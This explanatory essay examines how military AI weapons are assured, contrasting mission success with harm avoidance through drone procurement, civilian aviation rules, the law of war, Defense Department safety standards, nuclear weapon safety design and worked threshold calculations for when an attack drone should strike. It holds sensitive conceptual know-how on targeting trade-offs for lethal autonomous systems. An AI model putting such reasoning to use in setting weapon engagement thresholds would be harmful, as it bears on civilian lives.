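# Mission success and harm avoidance in the assurance of military AI

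## What do a military and a civilian regulator each want assured?

In engineering, assurance is evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated claim about a system. Armed forces need it for artificial intelligence (AI) because they now use AI in drones, targeting tools and planning software, and somebody has to decide when such a system is good enough to use. Defense programs mostly seek assurance that a system will do what its commanders want, while civilian safety regimes mostly seek assurance that it will not hurt people. Good engineering often serves both aims, but a weapon is meant to hurt someone, so a military buyer cannot simply adopt the civilian requirement.

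### One drone, two claims

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense published the results of a competition among small attack drones. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, the winner was the Shrike 10 Fiber, a single-use, four-rotor drone that flies into its target. One version has two cameras. The operator marks a target up to a kilometer away and the second camera tracks it, so the drone can steer itself through the last stretch even if the enemy jams the control link. Other designs leave more to the machine. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that chose its own target with the help of a map drawn by a human.

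A commander who sends such a drone at an enemy vehicle wants proof that it will reach and destroy the vehicle, even under jamming and when flown by a soldier with little practice. The department's competition came close to testing that. Soldiers got two hours of training, then attacked fixed targets in the open at up to 6.6 miles and in a congested urban setting at up to 1.2 miles. The score, out of 100, combined results from those two kinds of mission with the soldiers' ratings and an estimate of how many drones each company could make. The Shrike scored 99.3 and the runner-up 87.5. None of the four components measured harm to anyone other than the target. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) quotes a statement from officials: "We are buying drones based on how they performed in the missions."

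The department ordered 30,000 drones after the first round. It plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of the second, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The department, also called the War Department, gives a goal of more than 200,000 lethal, AI-enabled drones by 2027 in *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

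If a surveyor flew the same aircraft over an American town, with a better camera and no warhead, it would fall under the civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (eCFR, 2016), part of the federal code, requires the pilot to make sure that the drone poses no undue hazard to other people, aircraft or property if control fails for any reason. For flights over people, the FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) set up four categories, the first three based on the risk of injury to people on the ground. Category 2 allows only drones whose impact would injure a person less severely than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy, which is the energy of an 11-pound weight after a one-foot fall.

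The civilian regulator wants proof that nobody under the drone will be badly hurt, whatever goes wrong. It leaves the surveyor to worry about getting the pictures. Under the reporting rule, a pilot must report a serious injury, any loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property "other than the small unmanned aircraft". A drone could crash on every flight without the pilot having to report it, as long as it caused none of these harms.

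### Two kinds of assurance, four outcomes

*Mission-completion assurance* is assurance that a system will reliably do what its commanders intend, including against an enemy. *Harm-avoidance assurance* is assurance that a system will not cause injury or damage beyond a set limit, whether or not it does its job. These are labels for analysis, not official categories, and a real program usually gathers some evidence of each kind. The distinction has precedents inside the military. A Naval Surface Warfare Center technical report on how the US Navy certifies systems has separate headings for "safety risk" and "mission risk".

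Each use of the attack drone ends in one of four ways. In the table, "unintended harm" means injury or damage above whatever limit applies, to anyone or anything other than the lawful target.

| Outcome | Example | For mission completion | For harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission done, no unintended harm | The drone destroys an enemy truck and hurts nobody else | Success | Success |
| Mission done, unintended harm | The drone destroys the truck and kills a family in the next house | Success | Failure |
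| Mission not done, no unintended harm | The drone loses sight of the truck and falls in an empty field | Failure | Success |
| Mission not done, unintended harm | The drone mistakes a school bus for the truck | Failure | Failure |

The verdicts differ in the two middle rows, so one drone can do better than another on mission success and worse on harm. Suppose that 100 flights of drone A fall into the four rows as 80, 5, 12 and 3, and that 100 flights of drone B fall as 60, 1, 38 and 1. Drone A completes 85 missions and causes unintended harm on 8 flights. Drone B completes 61 and causes it on 2. A commander will probably want A and a regulator would rather license B, and both have read their figures correctly. The harm figure can't be calculated from the success figure, and a drone that never flies causes no harm even though it completes no missions.

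The second row also depends on how the commander words the order. The strike that kills the neighbors is a success if the order is only to destroy the truck, but if the order also says to leave the house standing, the strike fails both at the mission and at avoiding harm. A commander can therefore write a limit on harm into the mission, but the people who design the test must also include that limit for it to be measured.

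### Whose injury counts

Three groups of people stand in the way of a weapon, and "harm" has a different meaning for each.

Operators and the friendly forces around them are in much the same position as factory workers. The Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, opens with a commitment to protect personnel from "accidental death, injury, or occupational illness" while the department carries out its mission. The U.S. Army's *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation* gives a similar purpose for the Army test command's safety work, which is to have soldiers come home after accomplishing their mission. The word "accidental" limits what the standard means by safety, so it covers a drone exploding in its operator's hands but not the injury a drone causes when it explodes against an enemy vehicle.

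A civilian regulator is mainly concerned with bystanders. In war, bystanders are civilians, and the law protects them, their homes and other civilian objects.

Then there are lawful targets, which the weapon is meant to harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) lists these as combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The law still gives these people some protection by forbidding weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which the International Court of Justice defined in 1996 as harm greater than legitimate military objectives make unavoidable. The belief that deliberate blinding causes such suffering inspired the ban on using lasers against soldiers' eyes.

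People and things also move from one group to another. A civilian train can become a military objective when an army uses it to carry weapons. A civilian who joins the fighting loses protection while taking part. The designer of a lawnmower doesn't have to account for such changes, because there is never anyone the mower is allowed to injure.

This is why the civilian aim of avoiding harm cannot be applied to the military unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which the British government published and more than 100 independent experts helped to write, defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. It defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally, which, taken literally, includes every successful strike on a lawful target. An older American definition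 has the same problem. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, states that AI systems should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. An attack drone that met this standard during an attack would fail at its task. A usable definition for weapons needs an exception for lawful targets and some limit on harm to everyone else.

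The civilian practice of stopping when in doubt does not always suit military systems either. NIST lists the ability to shut a system down among the practical approaches to safety, which is sensible for a surveyor's drone. But a Navy training text, *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, describes a switch that bypasses the cut-off that normally protects a shipboard computer from overheating, because in battle the crew may need the computer to keep running whatever the temperature. If the computer is helping to defend the ship, shutting it down to protect the hardware puts the crew at risk.

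### The law of war in place of product safety

Civilian regulators largely leave the assurance of military AI to others. The FAA's rules for small drones apply to civil aircraft. The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, excludes systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes (*Article 2*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A company that also sells such a system to hospitals still has to comply for that use. The legislators excluded military systems because military activity comes under public international law, which they judged the more appropriate framework (*Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

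The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, is the part of that framework that applies to attacks. The ICRC explains three basic rules on how a party to a conflict may fight.

*Distinction* means that attackers must always distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only at the latter. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include firing at no particular military objective and using weapons that can't be aimed at a specific one or whose effects can't be limited. Using a drone that could not tell a tank from a tractor in an area with both would raise the question of whether its attacks were indiscriminate.

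*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack likely to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attackers anticipate.

*Precautions in attack* are the steps attackers must take before and during an operation. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize incidental harm to civilians, and hold off if the harm looks excessive. They must also give effective warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

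Of the three, proportionality is the least like a civilian safety limit. The FAA's limit of 11 foot-pounds is the same whether the drone is carrying medicine or filming a wedding. Under proportionality, the harm that attackers may accept rises with the military advantage they expect, so nobody can state the limit without first stating what the mission is worth. The strike in the second row of the table, which kills the family next door, may therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on what the attackers could expect when they launched it. Testing can inform that judgment by showing how often a drone confuses two kinds of vehicle, or how far its fragments fly, but a person still has to weigh the lives against the advantage.

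### What the White House asks for

The main American statement of the standards military AI must meet is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. It requires the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to assure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" by design and complies with applicable laws, government policies and guidance. They must also use testing, evaluation, validation and verification to assure its confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. The memorandum bars suppliers from being able to switch off or alter a system without the government's approval, and orders an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

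The memorandum defines each of the four properties, but the illustrative examples in the last column do not come from it.

| Property | Definition in NSPM-11, in substance | What a failure could look like in an attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | The motor cuts out on the way to the truck |
| Robustness | Keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions | Smoke hides the truck and the drone cannot find it again |
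| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives | Told to attack trucks, the drone keeps favoring cars |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed | The operator sees it turn the wrong way and cannot call it back |

The memorandum defines reliability and robustness in terms of performance, and steerability and controllability in terms of command. None of the four definitions includes injury, and although the memorandum's eleven defined terms include "AI security", safety is not among them. The contrast is sharpest for robustness, because civilian authors use the same word. Bengio and colleagues define it as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances. NIST starts from nearly the same wording as the White House, about maintaining a level of performance, but adds that a system in an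 unexpected setting should also minimize potential harm to people.

Its definition of "AI incident response" has the same emphasis, covering degraded performance and the loss or spillage of data. A strike that killed bystanders while every component worked as specified would not obviously count as an incident, whereas the FAA requires pilots to report injuries.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, reads the four terms in much this way. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of commentaries by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen interprets "steerable" as steerable to the commander's intent, meaning the purpose and end state that a commander sets for subordinates and systems to serve. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change from the Biden administration's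 memorandum, so the emphasis on command should not be treated as new in June 2026.

The White House also addressed harm to civilians. The opening section lists "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" among the things AI can make possible, but that passage sets no test for this benefit. The requirement to comply with applicable law has more force because that law includes the law of war, which imposes duties toward civilians.

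The definitions also leave room for a limit on harm, because someone has to specify what "as required" and a "given set of objectives" mean. An official who writes a limit on civilian casualties into the requirements makes harm avoidance part of reliability. But if the only requirement is a hit rate, a drone can be reliable in the memorandum's sense and still kill a family living next to the target.

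## Is a reliable weapon a safe weapon?

Safety engineers treat reliability and safety as separate properties, and a weapon can have either one without the other. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued this for decades. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson defines reliability much as the White House memorandum does, as the probability that something meets its specified requirements, and defines safety as the absence of accidents. An accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss, whether or not the specification mentions it.

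In one Navy flight test, a system was reliable but unsafe. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a pilot who was ordered to aim at the aircraft ahead and fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile that was better placed. The pilot had followed instructions, and the software had done what its designers intended. No component had failed, so more reliable components would not have helped.

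The opposite kind of system fails often but harmlessly, a design engineers call fail-safe. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks will delay a lot of trains, but the broken wiring won't cause a collision.

Leveson explains how reliability and safety conflict by distinguishing between requirements, which come from the mission, and constraints, which limit the acceptable ways to carry it out. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and not poisoning the neighbors is a constraint on how it does so. A plant that leaks can still meet its production target every day. The conflict is direct in a nuclear bomb, because the most effective protections against accidental detonation, short of not building the bomb, also make it less likely to detonate when someone needs it to.

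Safety also depends on the surroundings. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places but less safe in the mall. Testers on a range can therefore learn more about a weapon's reliability than about its safety, unless they also simulate the people who might be nearby.

### How the Department of Defense manages accidents

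The American armed forces manage the risk of accidents through MIL-STD-882E, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* still lists it as active, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* gives September 27, 2023, as the date of the first set of changes. The categories here come from the 2012 text.

After documenting their approach, the engineers look for hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. They examine the hardware, the software, the people who use the system and the place where they use it.

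The engineers then rate each hazard for severity and probability. The highest severity rating, "catastrophic", covers a possible death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. The lowest, "negligible", covers losses under $100,000 and injuries that don't cause anyone to miss a day of work. The lowest probability rating for a hazard that still exists is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. The two ratings together give a level of risk.

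| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

To reduce the risk, the engineers start with the most effective measures. If they can, they choose a design that removes the hazard. Otherwise they change the design to make the mishap rarer or milder, add devices that interrupt it, or install warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and for catastrophic and critical hazards they should avoid relying on these alone. They must also verify that the measures work.

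Some risk usually remains, and an official with the proper authority must formally accept it before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. This is called risk acceptance. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the users must also agree. If field experience shows that the risk is greater than the engineers thought, an official must accept the revised risk too.

The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the responsible authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. It sets no ceiling like the FAA's 11 foot-pounds, so an official may accept even a high risk. It describes the aim of system safety as acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost". Operational effectiveness is how well a system accomplishes its mission when typical users operate it in realistic conditions. Under the department's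 definition, the mission therefore limits how far engineers should go to make a system safe, whereas Leveson treats safety as a limit on how the system may pursue its mission.

### A drone that follows the wrong truck

After jamming cuts the control link of the self-steering attack drone discussed earlier, its tracking software may switch from the enemy truck the operator marked to a friendly truck nearby. The severity of this hazard is catastrophic because the people in the friendly truck could die.

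The probability is harder to settle. Suppose the software makes this mistake once in 5,000 flights, and all 30,000 drones in the department's first order carry it. The standard describes each level of probability both for a single item and for a fleet. For one drone, which flies only once, the mistake is unlikely but possible, so its probability is "remote" and the risk is serious. Across the fleet, the department should expect about six mistakes (30,000 ÷ 5,000). That fits the fleet description of "occasional", something that will occur several times, and the risk is high. A program can avoid this ambiguity by choosing numerical definitions of probability, which it must document.

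Estimating the error rate also takes a lot of testing. If a drone makes no such mistake in *n* independent test flights, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need about 15,000 flights without the mistake to show, with that confidence, that the rate is below one in 5,000, and about three million to call the mistake improbable.

The department's standard acknowledges that engineers cannot base the failure probability of a software function on historical data, so it has them rate how much control the software exercises. Nobody can intervene once the enemy has jammed the link, so the tracker belongs in the most autonomous of five categories. Because the severity is also catastrophic, the standard calls for the fullest scrutiny: an analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, along with in-depth safety testing. If the developers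 do not do this work, the program manager must record a high risk and decide whether to pay for it or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

The engineers could remove the hazard only by removing the automatic tracking, and then jamming would defeat the drone. They could instead make the drone break off its attack whenever the match with the marked truck becomes weak. Suppose this cuts the mistakes to one in 50,000 flights but also makes the drone abandon one good attack in ten. The department should then expect fewer than one mistake across the fleet. The risk drops from high to serious, but the matrix does not count the 3,000 abandoned attacks.

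### What counts as a mishap

The matrix omits the abandoned attacks because, when a drone falls in an empty field, the only mishap is the loss of a cheap drone. It also omits successful attacks because only unintentional harm counts as a mishap, and the deaths of enemy soldiers in the marked truck are intentional.

Civilian deaths are harder to classify. If the drone mistakes a school bus for the truck, the deaths are unintentional and fit the definition of a mishap. But a commander may order a strike on the truck knowing that it will probably kill the family in the next house. Those deaths are foreseen but are not the purpose of the attack, so it is unclear whether they count as "unintentional". Commanders and their lawyers would normally weigh them under the rule of proportionality. The standard counts harmful environmental effects as mishaps even when they result from planned events, but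 it makes no such exception for civilians killed in a planned attack.

An older standard rated mission failure and injury on one scale. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1983), known as MIL-STD-1629A and since canceled, had engineers examine how each of a system's parts or functions could fail and how each failure would affect mission success and the safety of people and equipment. Its severity scale graded both severe injury and major damage that led to loss of the mission as "critical". A drone motor that burned out on the way to the truck could therefore rank as critical. Under MIL-STD-882E, the same failure would be negligible if the drone cost less than $100,000 and hurt nobody when it fell.

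The older method started from failures, so it was poorly suited to finding an accident like the Navy's, in which every part worked. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) proposes starting from the losses that stakeholders want to prevent, which may include a failed mission. Engineers then look for any behavior that could cause those losses. A program that used this method could analyze the abandoned attacks and the friendly truck together, but it would still have to decide how many losses of one kind to accept to prevent losses of the other.

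### Always and never

The designers of nuclear weapons had to achieve both mission success and harm avoidance in one device. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. Engineers call this the always/never requirement.

Early on, the military resisted some of the features that would have served "never". Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts that in the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories wanted to add sensing switches to missile warheads, and the Army objected that an additional switch would hurt reliability. The Army had a point, because any part that can block an accidental detonation can also fail and block an intended one.

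In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two nuclear bombs fell out. One came down by parachute. The breakup and the fall damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, and only a low-voltage switch kept the firing signal from the explosives. Some of the mechanisms worked by sensing conditions such as acceleration or air pressure. Donnell (2011) points out in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that relying on such cues is flawed because a bomb falling by accident experiences much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

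Carl Walske, a Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set numerical limits in 1968, and the department still uses essentially the same ones:

- In normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, before the weapon receives its enabling signals, the chance must not exceed one in a million per accident.
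- If the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

Nobody could confirm these figures from experience, because too few weapons had been in accidents to support a statistical conclusion. Testing could not confirm them either. Donnell notes that destructive tests were extremely expensive and that no number of them could cover every possible accident. The engineers relied instead on the physical properties of the parts.

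Nuclear weapon engineers enclosed the components needed for a detonation inside a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy. The barrier has gates, called strong links, which open only for a complex pattern of electrical pulses. Lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to reproduce that pattern, and a wrong pattern locks the gate shut. A modern weapon has two strong links. A human must enter the pattern for the first, because the weapon does not store it. The second opens when sensors detect the expected flight path. Since a hot enough fire could destroy any barrier, the engineers also added weak links, which are parts that the weapon needs to detonate but that fail at a lower temperature than the barrier. By the time a fire gets through the barrier, the weapon can no longer produce a nuclear explosion.

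Several of these safety subsystems work together, but multiplying their failure rates gives the combined risk only if the failures are independent. If two independent subsystems each fail in one accident out of 1,000, both fail in one accident out of a million. Adding a third like them brings the figure to one in a billion. But if a shared manufacturing flaw could defeat both of the first two in one accident out of 10,000, their combined risk would also be about one in 10,000, or 100 times the limit.

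A nuclear weapon can be both reliable and safe because the two aims apply under different conditions. It has to be highly reliable in the conditions its designers expect in peace and war, but they deliberately let it become useless in a crash or a fire. They still had to compromise on safety in some warheads, which do without the explosive least likely to go off by accident because it is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind. The safety features also spread slowly, and according to Weaver only half of the stockpile had the full set by 1990. No American weapon has ever set off a nuclear explosion by accident, but that record is weak evidence for the one-in-a-million figure, since it also includes the near miss at Goldsboro.

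### Unexploded cluster munitions

A more reliable fuze makes a cluster munition both more effective in an attack and less dangerous to civilians afterward. These weapons scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area, and the dud rate is the share that fail to explode. If an attack releases 1,000 submunitions with a dud rate of 5 percent, 50 of them do nothing to the enemy and stay on the ground, where they may kill a farmer years later. At a dud rate of 1 percent, only 10 duds remain.

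The United States has not joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), so it can set its own limit on unexploded submunitions. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates required that cluster munitions used after 2018 leave less than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded, and allowed no waivers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions*, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced that policy on November 30, 2017, arguing that the United States must not lose its advantage over potential adversaries.

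According to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's review, the new policy lets commanders meet immediate military needs in extreme situations with munitions that miss the 1 percent standard, and it gives the department no deadline for replacing them. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* adds that the policy still sets standards for buying new cluster munitions.

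In his memo, Shanahan did not dispute the value of a lower dud rate, and he promised to keep the old weapons only until "enhanced and more reliable munitions" could replace them. The disagreement was about what to do in the meantime. A commander without a replacement will probably prefer a munition with a 5 percent dud rate to none, but people who live near the target have good reason to prefer none.

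The dud rate also leaves out some of the harm. A submunition that explodes on time in a village counts as a success. And the total number of duds can grow while the rate falls, if more submunitions are used. For example, 10,000 submunitions with a 5 percent dud rate leave 500 duds, but 100,000 with a 1 percent rate leave 1,000.

### Why learned systems are harder to assure

These methods work best when engineers know how a system can go wrong and can expect it to keep behaving as it did in tests. Leveson and Thomas list other assumptions behind traditional hazard analysis, including that components operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole system, and fail randomly enough for a probability to describe their failures. Ordinary software already violates the last assumption, because a program doesn't wear out like a bearing, and a design error in it causes the same failure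 whenever the same circumstances recur.

Learned systems, whose behavior comes from training on examples rather than from rules programmers wrote, are harder to assure. The nuclear engineers could rely on a weak link because its behavior follows from a property they could measure, such as a melting point. The part will melt at that temperature whether the fire began in a truck or an aircraft, so they did not have to foresee every fire. A neural network that recognizes trucks has no such property. Its response to a truck under an unfamiliar camouflage net depends on a great many numbers set by training, and engineers can inspect every one without learning what the network will do. The code analysis that MIL-STD-882E requires for the most critical software therefore reveals much less about a network than about a conventional program.

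The other nuclear safeguards do not transfer easily either. A strong link responds only to a signal that nothing else is likely to imitate, but an enemy truck gives off no such signal, and its crew has good reason to disguise it. Adding a second network as a check may achieve less than the multiplication suggests, because two networks trained on similar pictures can misread the same vehicle. If 30,000 drones run identical software, they can all make the same errors. Retraining the network to correct one mistake can change how it responds elsewhere, so the earlier test results may no longer apply.

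In a 2019 essay, Leveson calls AI "unassurable" and advises keeping it out of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry orders to respond. That advice is practical where simpler hardware can do the job, but harder to follow for a drone that must find a moving truck after losing its control link, because no simple mechanism can do that. Engineers can still keep some safety functions separate from the AI. A mechanical fuze that cannot arm until the drone has flown a set distance protects the operator at launch, however badly the AI tracker works, but it does not protect a bus near the target, because by then the fuze has armed and only the tracker can tell the bus from the truck.

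## When does finishing the mission conflict with avoiding harm?

Finishing the mission conflicts with avoiding harm whenever a weapon has to act on an uncertain identification. If an attack drone strikes only vehicles that are almost certainly enemy trucks, it will spare school buses but let some trucks escape. Fewer trucks will escape if it strikes anything that looks roughly like a truck, but it will hit more buses. With the same sensor and software, reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other.

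Here, "hostile" means a lawful, intended target. A *wrong engagement* is an attack on any other person or object. A *missed engagement* is a failure to attack a hostile.

### How sure is sure enough?

Let *p* be the probability that a vehicle is hostile, given what the drone's sensors show. If the drone attacks, the chance of a wrong engagement is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_wrong, where C_wrong is the cost of a wrong engagement. If the drone holds off, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed one. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

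(1 − *p*) × C_wrong < *p* × C_miss

which rearranges to

*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any choice between two classes. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If the two errors are equally bad, the drone should attack when the probability that the target is hostile is above 50 percent. If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed hostile target, the threshold is 90 percent, and at 99 times it is 99 percent. It can therefore make sense to hold fire on a vehicle that is probably hostile, just as a bank, in Elkan's example, may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

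The rule can also lower the threshold. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrong engagement, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and under the rule the drone should attack even vehicles that are probably harmless. It is hard to see how an attack on a probable civilian car could meet the duty to verify targets under the law of war. The law gives no percentage, but it limits how far a high value on the mission can lower the threshold.

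So far the rule assumes that a correct attack does no harm. If destroying the truck would also kill the family next door, the attack does harm even when the identification is right. Call this harm H. It offsets part of the attack's gain, so C_miss in the formula becomes C_miss − H. The threshold rises as H grows and reaches 100 percent when H equals C_miss. Once H is that large, no degree of certainty about the truck can justify the strike. Proportionality has roughly this structure, although the law provides no common unit for subtracting lives from military advantage.

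### An invented example with 1,100 vehicles

Imagine a force of drones searching an area that contains 100 hostile vehicles and 1,000 others. The drones have two settings. The figures are invented.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hostile vehicles detected | 95% | 80% |
| Share of other vehicles mistaken for hostile | 5% | 0.5% |
| Hits | 95 | 80 |
| Missed engagements | 5 | 20 |
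| Wrong engagements | 50 | 5 |

The total loss is 5 × C_miss + 50 × C_wrong under setting A and 20 × C_miss + 5 × C_wrong under setting B. Moving from B to A prevents 15 misses but adds 45 wrong engagements, so A is better only if 15 × C_miss is greater than 45 × C_wrong, that is, if a miss is more than three times as bad as a wrong engagement. The threshold formula gives the same result. Of the 60 extra vehicles that A attacks, 15 (25 percent) are hostile, and 25 percent is the threshold when a miss is exactly three times as bad.

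A is the better choice on detection rate alone, but more than a third of its attacks hit the wrong thing, because its 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to ten times as many vehicles as its detection rate does.

Whether A or B is better depends on the surroundings. In an armored battle in a desert, with 1,000 hostile vehicles and 100 others, moving from B to A would prevent 150 misses and add between four and five wrong engagements. A would then be better unless a wrong engagement were more than about 33 times as bad as a miss.

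The mix of vehicles also affects *p* itself. Suppose developers train the software on equal numbers of hostile and other vehicles, and it correctly gives one vehicle a 90 percent chance of being hostile under those conditions. A theorem of Elkan's shows how to correct that figure for a different mix, provided each kind of vehicle looks the same as it did in training. With ten other vehicles for every hostile one, the 90 percent falls to about 47 percent, so a drone that kept using the uncorrected figure would greatly overestimate the chance that the vehicle is hostile.

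### Who sets the costs?

Developers set these costs even if they never discuss them. Elkan points out that standard learning methods maximize accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 50 percent. A developer who keeps that default treats attacking a bus and losing a truck as equally bad.

Civilian researchers sometimes publish the weight they give to each kind of error. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) concerns software that helps decide whether to offer a donated kidney in the normal sequence or outside it. The study weights one kind of mistake half as heavily as the other, which gives a threshold of two-thirds, and lists the seven ratios it tests. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robot acts alone when it is confident enough and otherwise defers. When an error was weighted half as heavily as a deferral, the best policy was to act on every prediction. When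 it was weighted 20 times as heavily, the robot deferred often. The people who deploy the robot must choose the ratio, because the method can't supply it.

For a weapon, setting the ratio involves putting a value on lives. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, acknowledge that assigning such values can be "difficult or immoral". They mention an alternative, which is to give errors on the rarer class more weight in proportion to its rarity. In the invented example, harmless vehicles outnumber hostile ones ten to one, so this convention would treat missing a hostile truck as ten times as bad as attacking a harmless vehicle, and the drones would attack anything with more than a 9 percent chance of being hostile. The convention is reasonable for detecting credit card fraud, but nobody should use it in a weapon without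 deliberately deciding to.

In another proposal, *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), an autonomous system runs simulations with different levels of force protection and proportionality, derives the weights itself and then decides whether to fire. People would still influence the weights by choosing the simulations and the derivation method, but a commander would find it harder to see what the weights were or to object to them.

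A human operator who must approve each attack adds a second threshold for deciding what counts as a target. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the machine and the human each have their own threshold, and an attack goes ahead only if both are met. The operator can prevent some wrong engagements but cannot recover a target that the machine has already dismissed. If the operator's threshold is not written down, the balance between wrong engagements and missed targets may change from one shift to the next.

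### Weighing harm or capping it

A program can minimize a weighted total of harm and other losses, as in the example. This approach resembles proportionality. Alternatively, the program can set a cap on harm and maximize mission success within it, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson approach. The FAA's injury limit for drones is such a cap.

If officials cap wrong engagements at 10 in the invented example, they rule out setting A, however valuable the trucks are. But if they set the cap at 50, they would choose A even when missing a truck hardly matters, because harm within the cap doesn't affect the choice. A weighted total counts every wrong engagement, so engineers have a reason to prevent them even within the cap. A program can use both methods by choosing the setting with the lowest weighted total among those that meet the cap.

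As long as conditions stay the same, engineers can usually weight mission value against harm in a way that produces the same threshold as a given cap. If the mission becomes more valuable, the weighted total gives a lower threshold, but the cap still applies. Officials also have to specify what the cap limits, because a 0.5 percent limit on false alarms allows 5 wrong engagements among 1,000 harmless vehicles and 50 among 10,000.

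In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Air Force researchers Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) modeled a real kind of weapon, a flying munition that searches an area for one target and can attack only once. The area also contains about 25 false targets on average. With no cap on the chance of attacking a false target, the best fixed setting gave a 53.5 percent chance of attacking the real target and a 31.8 percent chance of attacking a false one. Capping the chance of attacking a false target at 20 percent, about 12 points lower, reduced the chance of attacking the real one by about 5 points, to 48.3 percent.

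The model also shows how small error rates accumulate. At the uncapped setting, the sensor mistakes only about 2.5 percent of the false targets it encounters for real ones, but it encounters so many that the risk for the whole flight reaches nearly a third.

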